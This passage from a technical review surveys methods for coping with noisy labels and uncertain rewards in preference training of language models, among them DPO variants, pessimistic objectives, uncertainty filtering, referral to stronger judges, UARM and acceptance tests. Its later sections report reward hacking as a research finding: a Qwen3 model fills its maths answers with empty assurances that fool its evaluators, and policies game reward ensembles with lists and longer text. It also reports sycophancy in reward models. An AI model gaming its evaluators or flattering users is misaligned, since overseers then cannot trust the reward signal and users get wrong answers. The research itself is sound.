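The width of the range doesn't depend on how many people voted. Setting $c=1/m$ for $m$ votes would make it measure estimation uncertainty, because the range would then extend one standard error either side of $q$. Kim and colleagues keep $c$ fixed because they think more data won't remove preference noise, including human subjectivity. The method therefore treats a lasting 60–40 difference in taste the same as a 3–2 vote. This avoids counting the minority's labels as mistakes, but the policy also loses a real majority preference. With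 a single hard label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the range has no width and the method becomes ordinary DPO, even though estimation uncertainty is greatest in this case. Kim and colleagues suggest softening such labels slightly, for example from 1 to $1-\epsilon$.

In the experiments, DPO-PRO helped mainly when the labels were very bad. The researchers trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using preference probabilities from a reward model and adding noise by mixing each probability with its opposite. At a mixing rate of 60%, which makes the average label misleading, DPO-PRO's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses 22–24% of the time according to the reward model, compared with 21.8% for DPO. A method that learns less from each pair has an obvious advantage when most labels are wrong. At 30%, DPO did slightly better than all three versions of DPO-PRO, although the paper's text describes DPO-PRO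 as ahead at every noise level.

On a second task, designing reward functions for a maternal-health programme, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons without noise and 64% with it, while DPO won 55% and 45%. There is no obvious reason for noise to improve a policy so much, so results may vary widely between runs.

### Penalising uncertain responses

Houliston and colleagues carry over the reward penalty used in reinforcement learning. If $u(y)$ is the uncertainty of a response's reward, replacing the reward $r$ by $r-u$ and repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

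$$-\log\sigma(g+\Delta), \qquad \Delta = u(y_w)-u(y_l).$$

The pair's weight becomes $\sigma(-g-\Delta)$, so the update shrinks when the winner is more uncertain than the loser and grows when it is less uncertain. If both responses are equally uncertain, $\Delta$ is zero and the penalty has no effect, however large the uncertainties are.

The table compares the updates for one pair when the policy disagrees with the label ($g=-2$), when training starts ($g=0$), and when the policy agrees with the label ($g=2$). The flip rate is 20%, and the winner's uncertainty exceeds the loser's by 1.

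| Method | $g=-2$ | $g=0$ | $g=2$ | Where a single label stops pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Never |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | $g=1.39$ |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | Never |
| Pair-specific loss with a 20% flip rate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | Never |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | Never |

At the start of training, cDPO, the pair-specific loss and the uncertainty penalty all make a much smaller update than DPO. They differ most when the policy disagrees with the label. In that case, the pair-specific loss gives the pair little weight because a flipped label is the more likely explanation, while the uncertainty penalty still allows most of the DPO update. Of the three, only cDPO limits how large the gap can grow.

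Houliston and colleagues prefer to multiply the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, so that equal uncertainties don't cancel. In the loss, this multiplies each response's implied reward by $e^{u/\tau}$. When both responses are equally uncertain, this has the same effect as raising $\beta$ for that pair, so a smaller change in the policy is enough to fit the label. However, the first updates are larger than under DPO because the same factor multiplies the gradient.

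The effect of the multiplication also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. It lowers a reward of 2 but raises a reward of −2, which makes an uncertain bad response look better. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the same response could be penalised or favoured.

Houliston and colleagues offer no guarantee or coverage assumption, and their experiment is small. They trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue data and took the uncertainties from five GPT-2 reward models. The multiplied version had an average score of 0.099, compared with −0.001 for DPO. The additive version scored at most 0.021, which is within sampling error of DPO. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain responses, the best multiplied version scored −0.07, compared with −0.27 for DPO.

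The same five reward models that supplied the uncertainties also judged the results, and one of the paper's examples shows that their scores can be misleading. When asked which herbs cure cancer, a policy trained with the additive penalty produced a list that included "Lampshade". The ensemble gave this answer a score of 3.1, compared with 0.6 for the human-preferred reply, which warned against using herbs. The five models disagreed about equally over both replies, so the uncertainty estimate did not flag the bad answer.

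### Staying close to what the data cover

The remaining methods address responses that the comparisons provide little information about. Their guarantees compare the trained policy with a target policy and require the data to cover only the target's responses. Ordinary DPO needs data that cover every policy it might learn, including bad ones.

**Adding a supervised loss.** Liu and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look as poor as possible next to a baseline. The policy maximises

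$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the reward-model loss and $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength. Under some conditions the policy and the adversary can swap places, so that the adversary chooses first. The best policy for a given reward then has the exponential form that DPO starts from. Substituting it cancels the normalising constants and leaves, apart from a constant,

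$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{base}}\mid x)\big].$$

If the baseline consists of the preferred responses, the second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on those responses. In the three-response example, this loss removes the bad solution by pushing the first response's probability up to 1.

The resulting method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), beat DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons for two models of about 7 billion parameters. With only 150 prompts per model, neither result is clearly different from 50%. RPO also scored higher on two public benchmarks. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for one model, but only 15.5% against 15.4% for the other. Liu and colleagues also cite the higher probability of preferred responses as evidence of less overoptimisation, but this evidence is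 weak because the added loss directly rewards that higher probability.

**A stronger penalty on rare responses.** Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak, and add one based on the chi-squared divergence. It grows with

$$C^\pi = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If the reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of $e$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most $e\sqrt{C^\pi}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If training raises one response's probability from 0.1% to 50%, the KL divergence is only about 2.8, but $C^\pi$ is about 250, so the average reward error could be nearly $16e$.

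The new algorithm, χPO, is DPO with $\log\rho$ replaced by $\rho+\log\rho$ and very large gaps clipped. If the overrated response in the report's first example is rare, the added $\rho$ cuts its extra weight from a factor of 148 to about 4.5.

The guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, and that the implied reward gap between any two responses, including unlabelled ones, is limited. The second assumption matters because χPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the labelled pair. In the three-response example, the loss alone allows the same bad solution as DPO's.

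**An ensemble of policies.** Many public datasets break the assumption about the source of the responses. Those in UltraFeedback, for instance, came from many models, including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method, PEPO, that doesn't need to know where they came from. It splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each with a low-rank adapter, and combines them as

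$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)},$$

where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ centres each policy's implied rewards on the prompt. Suppose two policies with equal centring terms give three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. The minimums are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.1, so the combined policy picks the first response 73% of the time. To sample from it exactly, one policy proposes a response and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, which takes longer when they disagree. The main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

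The table compares the three guarantees. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $C$ is each paper's own measure of how poorly the data cover the target policy.

| Method | Shortfall in quality grows with | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | $C^2/\sqrt n$ | Reward functions that allow the swap, and a baseline that the data cover |
| χPO | $\sqrt{C/n}$ if the developer tunes $\beta$ to $C$, otherwise $C/\sqrt n$ | General policies, with responses from the reference policy |
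| PEPO | $\sqrt{C/n}$ | A finite list of prompts and responses, from any source |

None of these bounds gives a useful number for a real language model. For rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the RPO bound exceeds 50, ten times the range of rewards. PEPO's bound also grows with the number of possible responses. For a single prompt and the $10^{94}$ possible 20-token responses considered earlier, its theorem requires about 1,500 policies, while the experiments used two or three. Huang and colleagues also prove that a loss like RPO's can lose its guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, and the set a neural network can represent is not. The theory gives a reason to expect less damage from poor coverage, but it does not guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

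Barla and colleagues compared the three approaches on UltraFeedback, each at its best epoch. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

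The win rate of ordinary DPO rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss didn't select its best checkpoint. These are the most direct results on overoptimisation among the pessimistic DPO methods, but the UltraFeedback dataset favours PEPO because it violates an assumption the other methods make. Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's advantage to be smaller when the reference policy wrote the responses. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate each answer.

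### Wrong labels and missing data

Label corrections can reduce the damage from wrong labels, but they do not protect against missing data. Like DPO, they depend only on the gap between the two labelled responses, so in the three-response example the policy can still move probability to the unlabelled bad response under any of these corrections.

Pessimistic methods have the opposite weakness. If the single label in that example were wrong, RPO's supervised loss would train the policy to imitate the worse response. χPO would not guard against this error either, because both responses were common under the reference policy. PEPO can help when a mistake appears in only one part of the data, because the other policies may not learn it. But if annotators make the same mistake throughout the data, all of PEPO's policies will learn it. Conservative offline training can also make reward hacking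 worse in later reinforcement learning.

A developer with both problems could combine a label correction with a pessimistic method, for example by using cDPO's softened labels in RPO. RPO's supervised loss would then need a correction too, since it trains the model to copy every recorded winner, even when the label is wrong.

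## Discarding, down-weighting or referring uncertain cases

A developer who knows which scores are uncertain can leave the training objective unchanged and discard each uncertain case, give it less weight, or refer it to a better judge. The developer can also test the new policy on fresh comparisons after a round of training and return to the old policy if the new one fails.

These measures are gentler than a reward penalty, which pushes the policy away from uncertain responses. Discarding a case only removes its influence on training. This avoids penalizing good but unfamiliar responses, but it does little to discourage an exploit the policy has already learned.

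### Discarding uncertain cases

Lou and colleagues tested discarding in iterative DPO, which alternates between collecting new pairs and training on them. In each round, the policy generated several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them to form pairs. They kept only the less uncertain half of the pairs. Training with their reward model could leave the policy worse than before if this filter was not used. With the filter, the policy outperformed one trained with a standard reward model that closely matched the starting policy.

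The researchers don't describe a run that discarded a random half of the pairs. Discarding half the data also means training less in each round, which could help by itself when training is making the model worse. So the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which pairs to discard.

Lou and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a penalty on responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons. It did better with the penalty at thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, and best at 50, the loosest of the three. They suggest that the stricter thresholds left too few usable responses to learn from.

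A filter also changes the mix of topics in the data. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pairs come from everyday chat and 200 from questions about tax law, which were rare in the reward model's training data. If the filter keeps 460 chat pairs and 40 tax pairs, it discards half the data and cuts the share of tax questions from 20% to 8%. The policy then learns mostly from prompts that the reward model already handles well.

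This kind of skew is likely in practice. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that their reward model's uncertainty was consistently higher on two outside benchmarks than on data like its training set. Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems as unfamiliar material, and their reward models disagreed much more about these than about familiar conversations. Their paper prints three of the problems, including 233 × 6,124, each with a correct response, so a filter that removed such cases would discard right answers.

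The filter will also remove prompts on which people's tastes differ if the uncertainty estimate includes data noise, as the spread predicted by a single model from Lou and colleagues does. Creative writing could then lose more of its data than factual questions, even if the reward model predicts exactly how readers' preferences are divided.

A developer can limit the skew by setting a separate threshold for each type of prompt, such as one that discards the most uncertain quarter of chat pairs and another that discards the most uncertain quarter of tax pairs. This preserves the overall mix, but among tax questions the filter still favours the more familiar ones. Labelling a sample of the discarded pairs would show whether the reward model was wrong about them, and would add labelled data where the model has the least.

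### Referring uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Referral keeps uncertain cases in the training data but gets a more accurate score for them. Xu, Lu and colleagues used a fast preference model for most pairs and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Running DeepSeek-R1 on every pair would make training very slow.

The preference model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 pairs. It reads both responses together and estimates the difference in their rewards, so it avoids the arbitrary offsets that complicate the scores of single responses. Its uncertainty estimate is

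$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the pair, $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs cover well, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. This is close to the Bayesian linear head described earlier, and needs only one pass through the model. A pair similar to the training data has an uncertainty near 1, and an unfamiliar pair has a higher one. The researchers chose this measure because it reflects estimation uncertainty. A stronger judge can correct a reward model that lacks data, but it can't settle a difference in taste.

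They compared referring the most uncertain pairs with referring the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RM-Bench, the second benchmark in the table, tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in content when the style of the responses is misleading.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs referred | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
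| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without referral, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Referring every pair raised it to 92.3% and 88.1%. On RM-Bench, referring the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved 69% of the possible gain, while random referral achieved 45%, about in proportion to the share of pairs referred. This comparison is good evidence that the uncertainty estimates identify pairs on which the preference model is more likely to be wrong.

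The estimates worked better for some kinds of prompt than for others. On RewardBench's safety prompts, referring the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random referral raised it to 91.6%. The preference model was apparently confident in many of the safety mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 could correct, so referral based on uncertainty left them in place.

Referral also reduced time by a smaller proportion than it reduced calls, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. On RM-Bench, referring 44% of pairs took 53% as long as referring all of them.

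Xu, Lu and colleagues then trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. They calculated each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, by averaging its estimated reward differences from the other three. For a referred pair, the judge's verdict replaced the preference model's estimate.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy trained without referral scored 28.1%, and the one trained with the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs referred to the judge scored 29.8%. Referring a similar number at random gave 28.5%. The gain is small compared with the apparent variation between runs. One policy trained with 6.4% of pairs referred at random scored 26.5%, lower than with no referral, although better verdicts on a few pairs should not have lowered the score. On two other benchmarks, the policy trained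 with the most referrals also scored slightly higher than the one trained without any.

The judge could have too much influence, because it can only name a winner or declare a tie, and the method converts each win into a near-certain preference. If that preference is set at 99%, the reward difference is 4.6, whether the winner is slightly or vastly better. A few referred pairs could then outweigh all the others in a group. Asking the judge for a probability would avoid this.

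Referral helps only if the new judge makes fewer mistakes on the referred cases than the original one. If a developer already scores every response with a strong generative reward model, people may be the only better judges. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their labels to the training data, which would make referral a form of active learning.

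### How group-relative training amplifies an outlier

Down-weighting keeps an uncertain case but reduces its effect on the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used gridworlds and simulated robots, which are much simpler than language models. A recent proposal for language models builds on GRPO, an algorithm that favours responses scoring above their group's average.

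If a group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The full algorithm also limits how far each update can go and usually includes a KL penalty.

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives small differences in reward the same influence as large ones. Suppose four equally good responses score 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 because of small scoring errors. Their advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, so the policy learns from those errors as if they were real differences in quality.

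An outlier causes a different problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8, a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, and the mean of the four responses is 9. If the other two score 5 and 3, the advantages are 1.67 for the outlier, −0.15 for the concise answer, and −0.61 and −0.91 for the other two. The inflated score rewards the bad response and, by raising the mean, penalises the good one.

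### Reliability weights from interval widths

Pan and colleagues' method, UARM, reduces the influence of uncertain scores. It predicts a range of rewards for each response, adjusts the width of that range using held-out data, and weights the response's advantage according to that width.

The reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a set of quantiles, such as the value below which 90% of ratings should fall. For the 90% quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for every point the prediction is too low and 0.1 for every point it is too high. This loss is lowest when one rating in ten lies above the prediction. The predicted median serves as the reward.

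The quantiles divide the reward scale into bins that should each contain the same share of ratings, such as ten bins with 10% each. To calibrate the interval, the developer takes each response in a held-out calibration set and finds the smallest number of bins for which the narrowest block of that many neighbouring bins includes the actual rating. With 999 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the developer sorts these numbers in ascending order and takes the 900th. If it is nine, the interval for each new response is its narrowest block of nine neighbouring bins.

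This is a form of conformal prediction. If a new response comes from the same source as the 999, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th, in which case the interval contains the rating. This holds even if the predicted quantiles are poor, though the intervals may then be very wide.

**Weighting the advantages.** UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance $v_i$ and subtracts the average, $\bar v$, from the variance of the group's rewards:

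$$s^2 = \max(0,\ \sigma^2 - \bar v) + \zeta, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},$$

where $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The remainder, $s^2$, estimates how much the true rewards differ within the group. The first fraction in the advantage is a reliability weight, close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose the outlier in the example has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 4 each. The average noise variance is 28, the group's variance is 43.5, and $s^2$ is 15.5. The outlier gets a weight of 0.13 and the others get 0.79. The table shows the resulting advantages and some alternatives.

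| Method | Score 20 | Score 8 | Score 5 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.67 | −0.15 | −0.61 | −0.91 |
| UARM, outlier variance 100 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| UARM, outlier variance 146 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| UARM, outlier variance 200 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| UARM with a weighted mean, outlier variance 100 | 0.47 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.63 |
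| GRPO with the outlier discarded | none | 1.30 | −0.16 | −1.14 |

UARM cuts the outlier's advantage by more than three quarters, but it still penalises the concise answer, slightly more than GRPO does. This is because $\mu$ is an ordinary average, so the doubtful score of 20 counts as much as the others. Weighting the mean by reliability lowers it from 9 to about 6.1 and gives the concise answer a positive advantage. Discarding the outlier also works here, but it would be a mistake if the unusual response were excellent.

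The method's behavior also changes abruptly as the noise grows. When the outlier's variance rises from 100 to 146, the penalties on the other responses get larger, because $s$ shrinks. At 162, the average noise equals the variance of the whole group, and the update nearly vanishes for all four responses. So one very uncertain response can cancel what the policy would have learned from three reliable ones. A near-zero update makes sense when all the differences may be noise, as with the four nearly equal scores above, but here the scores of 8, 5 and 3 are fairly precise.

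The printed formula makes this more likely by overstating the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution that width is 3.29 standard deviations, so the result is twice the standard deviation and the variance is four times too large. If the true variances were 100, 4, 4 and 4, the formula would give 400, 16, 16 and 16. The average would be 112, far above 43.5, and the group would produce almost no update. Using half the width would correct the error.

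### How far the evidence for UARM goes

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets of rated responses. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty estimates and measured how well the method predicted the ratings of the half with lower uncertainty. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained. The baseline model had no uncertainty estimates, so its results are for a random half.

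| Dataset | Baseline, random half | Best of twelve other methods | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three, though by a small margin on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The measure depends on both how accurately a model predicts ratings and how well it recognises which predictions are accurate, so a model with better predictions overall would score well even if its uncertainty estimates were useless. Comparing each model's errors on the more certain half of its predictions with those on the less certain half would have tested the estimates more directly.

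The paper's abstract states that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the aligned model, but its experiments include no policy training. The limitations section leaves broader evaluation of policy training to future work. The reliability weights, the part of the method meant to prevent reward hacking, are therefore untested.

Interval width also reflects both noise in the data and uncertainty in the estimate, so UARM would keep reducing a divisive response's influence even if the developer knew its average rating almost exactly. Conversely, a model can predict a narrow range for an unfamiliar response only because its training data doesn't show how such responses are rated.

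Calibration doesn't rule out overconfidence of this kind, because the 90% guarantee is an average over responses like those in the calibration set. Suppose a tenth of the calibration responses are of an unusual type. The intervals could contain the rating for 99% of the ordinary responses but only 9% of the unusual ones and still average 90%. If training then made half the policy's responses unusual in this way, coverage would fall to 54%. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every response as data accumulate. This requires the predicted quantiles to become accurate and the ratings of each response to have a single peak, which the ratings of a divisive response may not have.

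A large change in the policy's responses could make the intervals unreliable. Recalibrating them on new ratings of the policy's latest responses would help, but the developer would have to keep collecting ratings throughout training.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole update

A developer can also judge the new policy as a whole. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a procedure for this in reinforcement learning generally. The procedure uses a fifth of the data to find one candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. It accepts the candidate if the bound reaches a chosen standard, such as the performance of the current policy, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

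The procedure was tested on a gridworld, a simulated car and a digital-marketing task. With an allowed error rate of 5%, it never accepted a policy that performed too poorly in the gridworld or the marketing task, and it accepted one less than 0.6% of the time in the car task. However, on the car task, the version of the test with the fewest assumptions was so cautious that it never changed the policy when it had only 50 recorded attempts.

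Thomas and colleagues estimate a new policy's performance from records of older policies, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the older ones did. This method works badly for long responses. If a new language model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the old model did, the response's weight is about 17,000, so a few records can dominate the estimate. A developer can instead generate responses from both models and ask people which they prefer.

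Suppose people compare the two policies on 400 held-out prompts, and the new one wins a share $\hat p$ of them. An approximate one-sided 95% lower bound on its true win rate is

$$\hat p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{400}}.$$

With 216 wins, the win rate is 54% and the lower bound is 49.9%, so the developer rejects the update. With 220 wins, the bound is 50.9%, and the developer accepts it.

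A good update can easily fail this test. If the new policy's true win rate is 55%, it passes about 64% of the time. At 52%, it passes only about 20% of the time, and raising that pass rate to 80% would take roughly 3,900 comparisons. The test therefore suits occasional decisions about large updates better than frequent decisions about small ones.

Testing several checkpoints raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the allowed error rate among the tests, so with ten checkpoints each test is allowed an error rate of only 0.5%. The 1.645 in the formula becomes 2.576, and the bounds for 216 and 220 wins fall to 47.6% and 48.6%. The developer now rejects both, and a checkpoint needs 226 wins to pass. Thomas and colleagues avoid this stricter threshold by choosing one candidate on separate data before testing it.

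The same problem arises when a developer repeats the test after every round of training. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) states that over any number of rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is at most twice the error rate of a single test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this limit to the single-test error rate multiplied by the number of rounds. At 5% per test, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

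*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applies the test to policies that coordinate several agents, and keeps the total error fixed by halving the error allowance each round. If the total is 5%, the allowance for the tenth round is about 0.005%, and a policy would need to win about 60% of 400 comparisons to pass. A developer who expects many rounds would probably want to spread the allowance more evenly.

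A rejected policy may still be better than the baseline on many prompts. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which does not concern language models, describes a procedure that uses the baseline policy's decision wherever the new policy abstains. It accepts this combination only if a corrected lower bound on the improvement over the baseline is above zero. A language-model developer could similarly keep both models and use the new one only for prompts where the evidence favours it.

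### An acceptance test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapt the procedure to language models. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. They then train the policy to maximise the reward while keeping a cautious estimate of its average cost below a threshold. Finally, they compute an upper confidence bound on the cost using held-out prompts, and return the policy only if the bound is below the threshold. If the policy fails this test, the developer can go back to the base model.

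In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed error rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This shows that the cautious training worked, but because all 30 candidates passed the test, the trials give little information about whether the test would catch a bad policy. Zero failures in 30 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

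The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may differ from people's judgments of the same responses. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, testing on more prompts will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. They note that this could stop being true if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

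The threshold is hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model to comparisons using only the Bradley–Terry loss, without the terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, added to separate the costs of harmful and harmless responses. This makes the zero point of the costs arbitrary, even though it can determine whether a policy passes at a threshold of zero. Comparing the new policy's cost with the old policy's on the same prompts would remove this problem.

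New human comparisons avoid the cost model's errors. Annotators judge responses that the new policy actually wrote, and they may notice a fault that every reward model in an ensemble missed. But the test still measures average performance. A policy could win 55% of comparisons overall while getting worse at medical questions, and detecting that would require enough comparisons on medical questions alone.

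### What AI companies disclose

Company researchers helped develop all three ways of handling individual cases. Lou's co-authors include staff from the Chinese AI company Baichuan, Xu and Lu's include staff from Amazon, and Pan's include staff from the social-media company Xiaohongshu. None of the papers, however, describes using its method to train a commercial model.

The training reports discussed earlier describe related practices, such as DeepSeek-V4's written rubrics and the human judgements that Reflection collects for Beam every two weeks. Both add judgement where a single learned score might fail, but neither requires estimating that score's uncertainty, so they are not evidence that these companies filter or weight training data by uncertainty.

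Reflection's schedule would suit an acceptance test. A developer with fresh comparisons every two weeks could reserve 400 prompts for comparing the new checkpoint with the previous one, and use the remaining labels to recalibrate the reward model. If five annotators judge each pair, the developer should count each prompt once, for example by majority vote, because five judgments of the same two responses provide much less information about the policy than five judgments of responses to different prompts.

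## Audits of errors that the estimates miss

Reward models can agree because they all make the same mistake, but most of the safeguards described so far treat agreement as a sign that a score is reliable. A shared error changes the average score without adding to the disagreement, so a penalty or filter based on disagreement has no effect on it. To find such errors, a developer needs information from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or known answers.

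### Twenty-five reward models and five shared flaws

*Helping or Herding?*, the 2023 Google study, tested how much an ensemble gains when its members differ from the start of pretraining. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. They did this at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, for Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, and news summaries that had to be consistent with the article.

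The 25 models for each task performed similarly on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more once optimisation began. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above an average summary. Scores from models that shared its pretraining showed 89% of that gain, while scores from models with different pretraining showed 76%. So an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning misses some errors that a more varied one can detect.

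The table compares the two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The best-of-n columns use the 3-billion-parameter reward models and show how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. The other columns use the 220-million-parameter reward models and show average scores after reinforcement learning on dialogue, at two KL coefficients. A larger T5 model judged all the results.

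| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 | Dialogue, KL coefficient 0.05 | Dialogue, KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Different fine-tuning, average | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different fine-tuning, average minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.75 | 1.22 |
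| Different pretraining, average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Different pretraining helped in every column. Halving the KL coefficient still lowered the judged score in every row, so none of these ensembles prevented overoptimisation at that size. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the less varied ensemble slightly in reinforcement learning and hurt the more varied one, but the scores have no error bars.

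The judge had learned from the same preferences as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. When the researchers instead used a PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs.

They also found five habits that training against the most varied ensemble did not prevent. In dialogue, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but roughly 50% of those from the policy trained on the ensemble's average. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. That makes sense for a policy rewarded only for factual consistency, because leaving out numbers avoids getting them wrong.

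These T5 models are old and small, but more recent reward models also share flaws. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them for sycophancy, the tendency to favour whatever the user believes. The test takes questions on which a reward model scores the correct answer higher, adds a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, and counts how often the model then scores the wrong answer higher. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, the rate ranged from 22% to 55%. Averaging the five models' scores would not remove a bias that is in the same direction in all of them.

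In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried evaluators from different model families. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics and rewarded it when an evaluator judged its answer correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging the verdicts of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

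### What averaging keeps and disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab explain these failures by splitting each judge's error into two parts. Leaving aside the prompt offsets discussed earlier, write judge $j$'s score for a response as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

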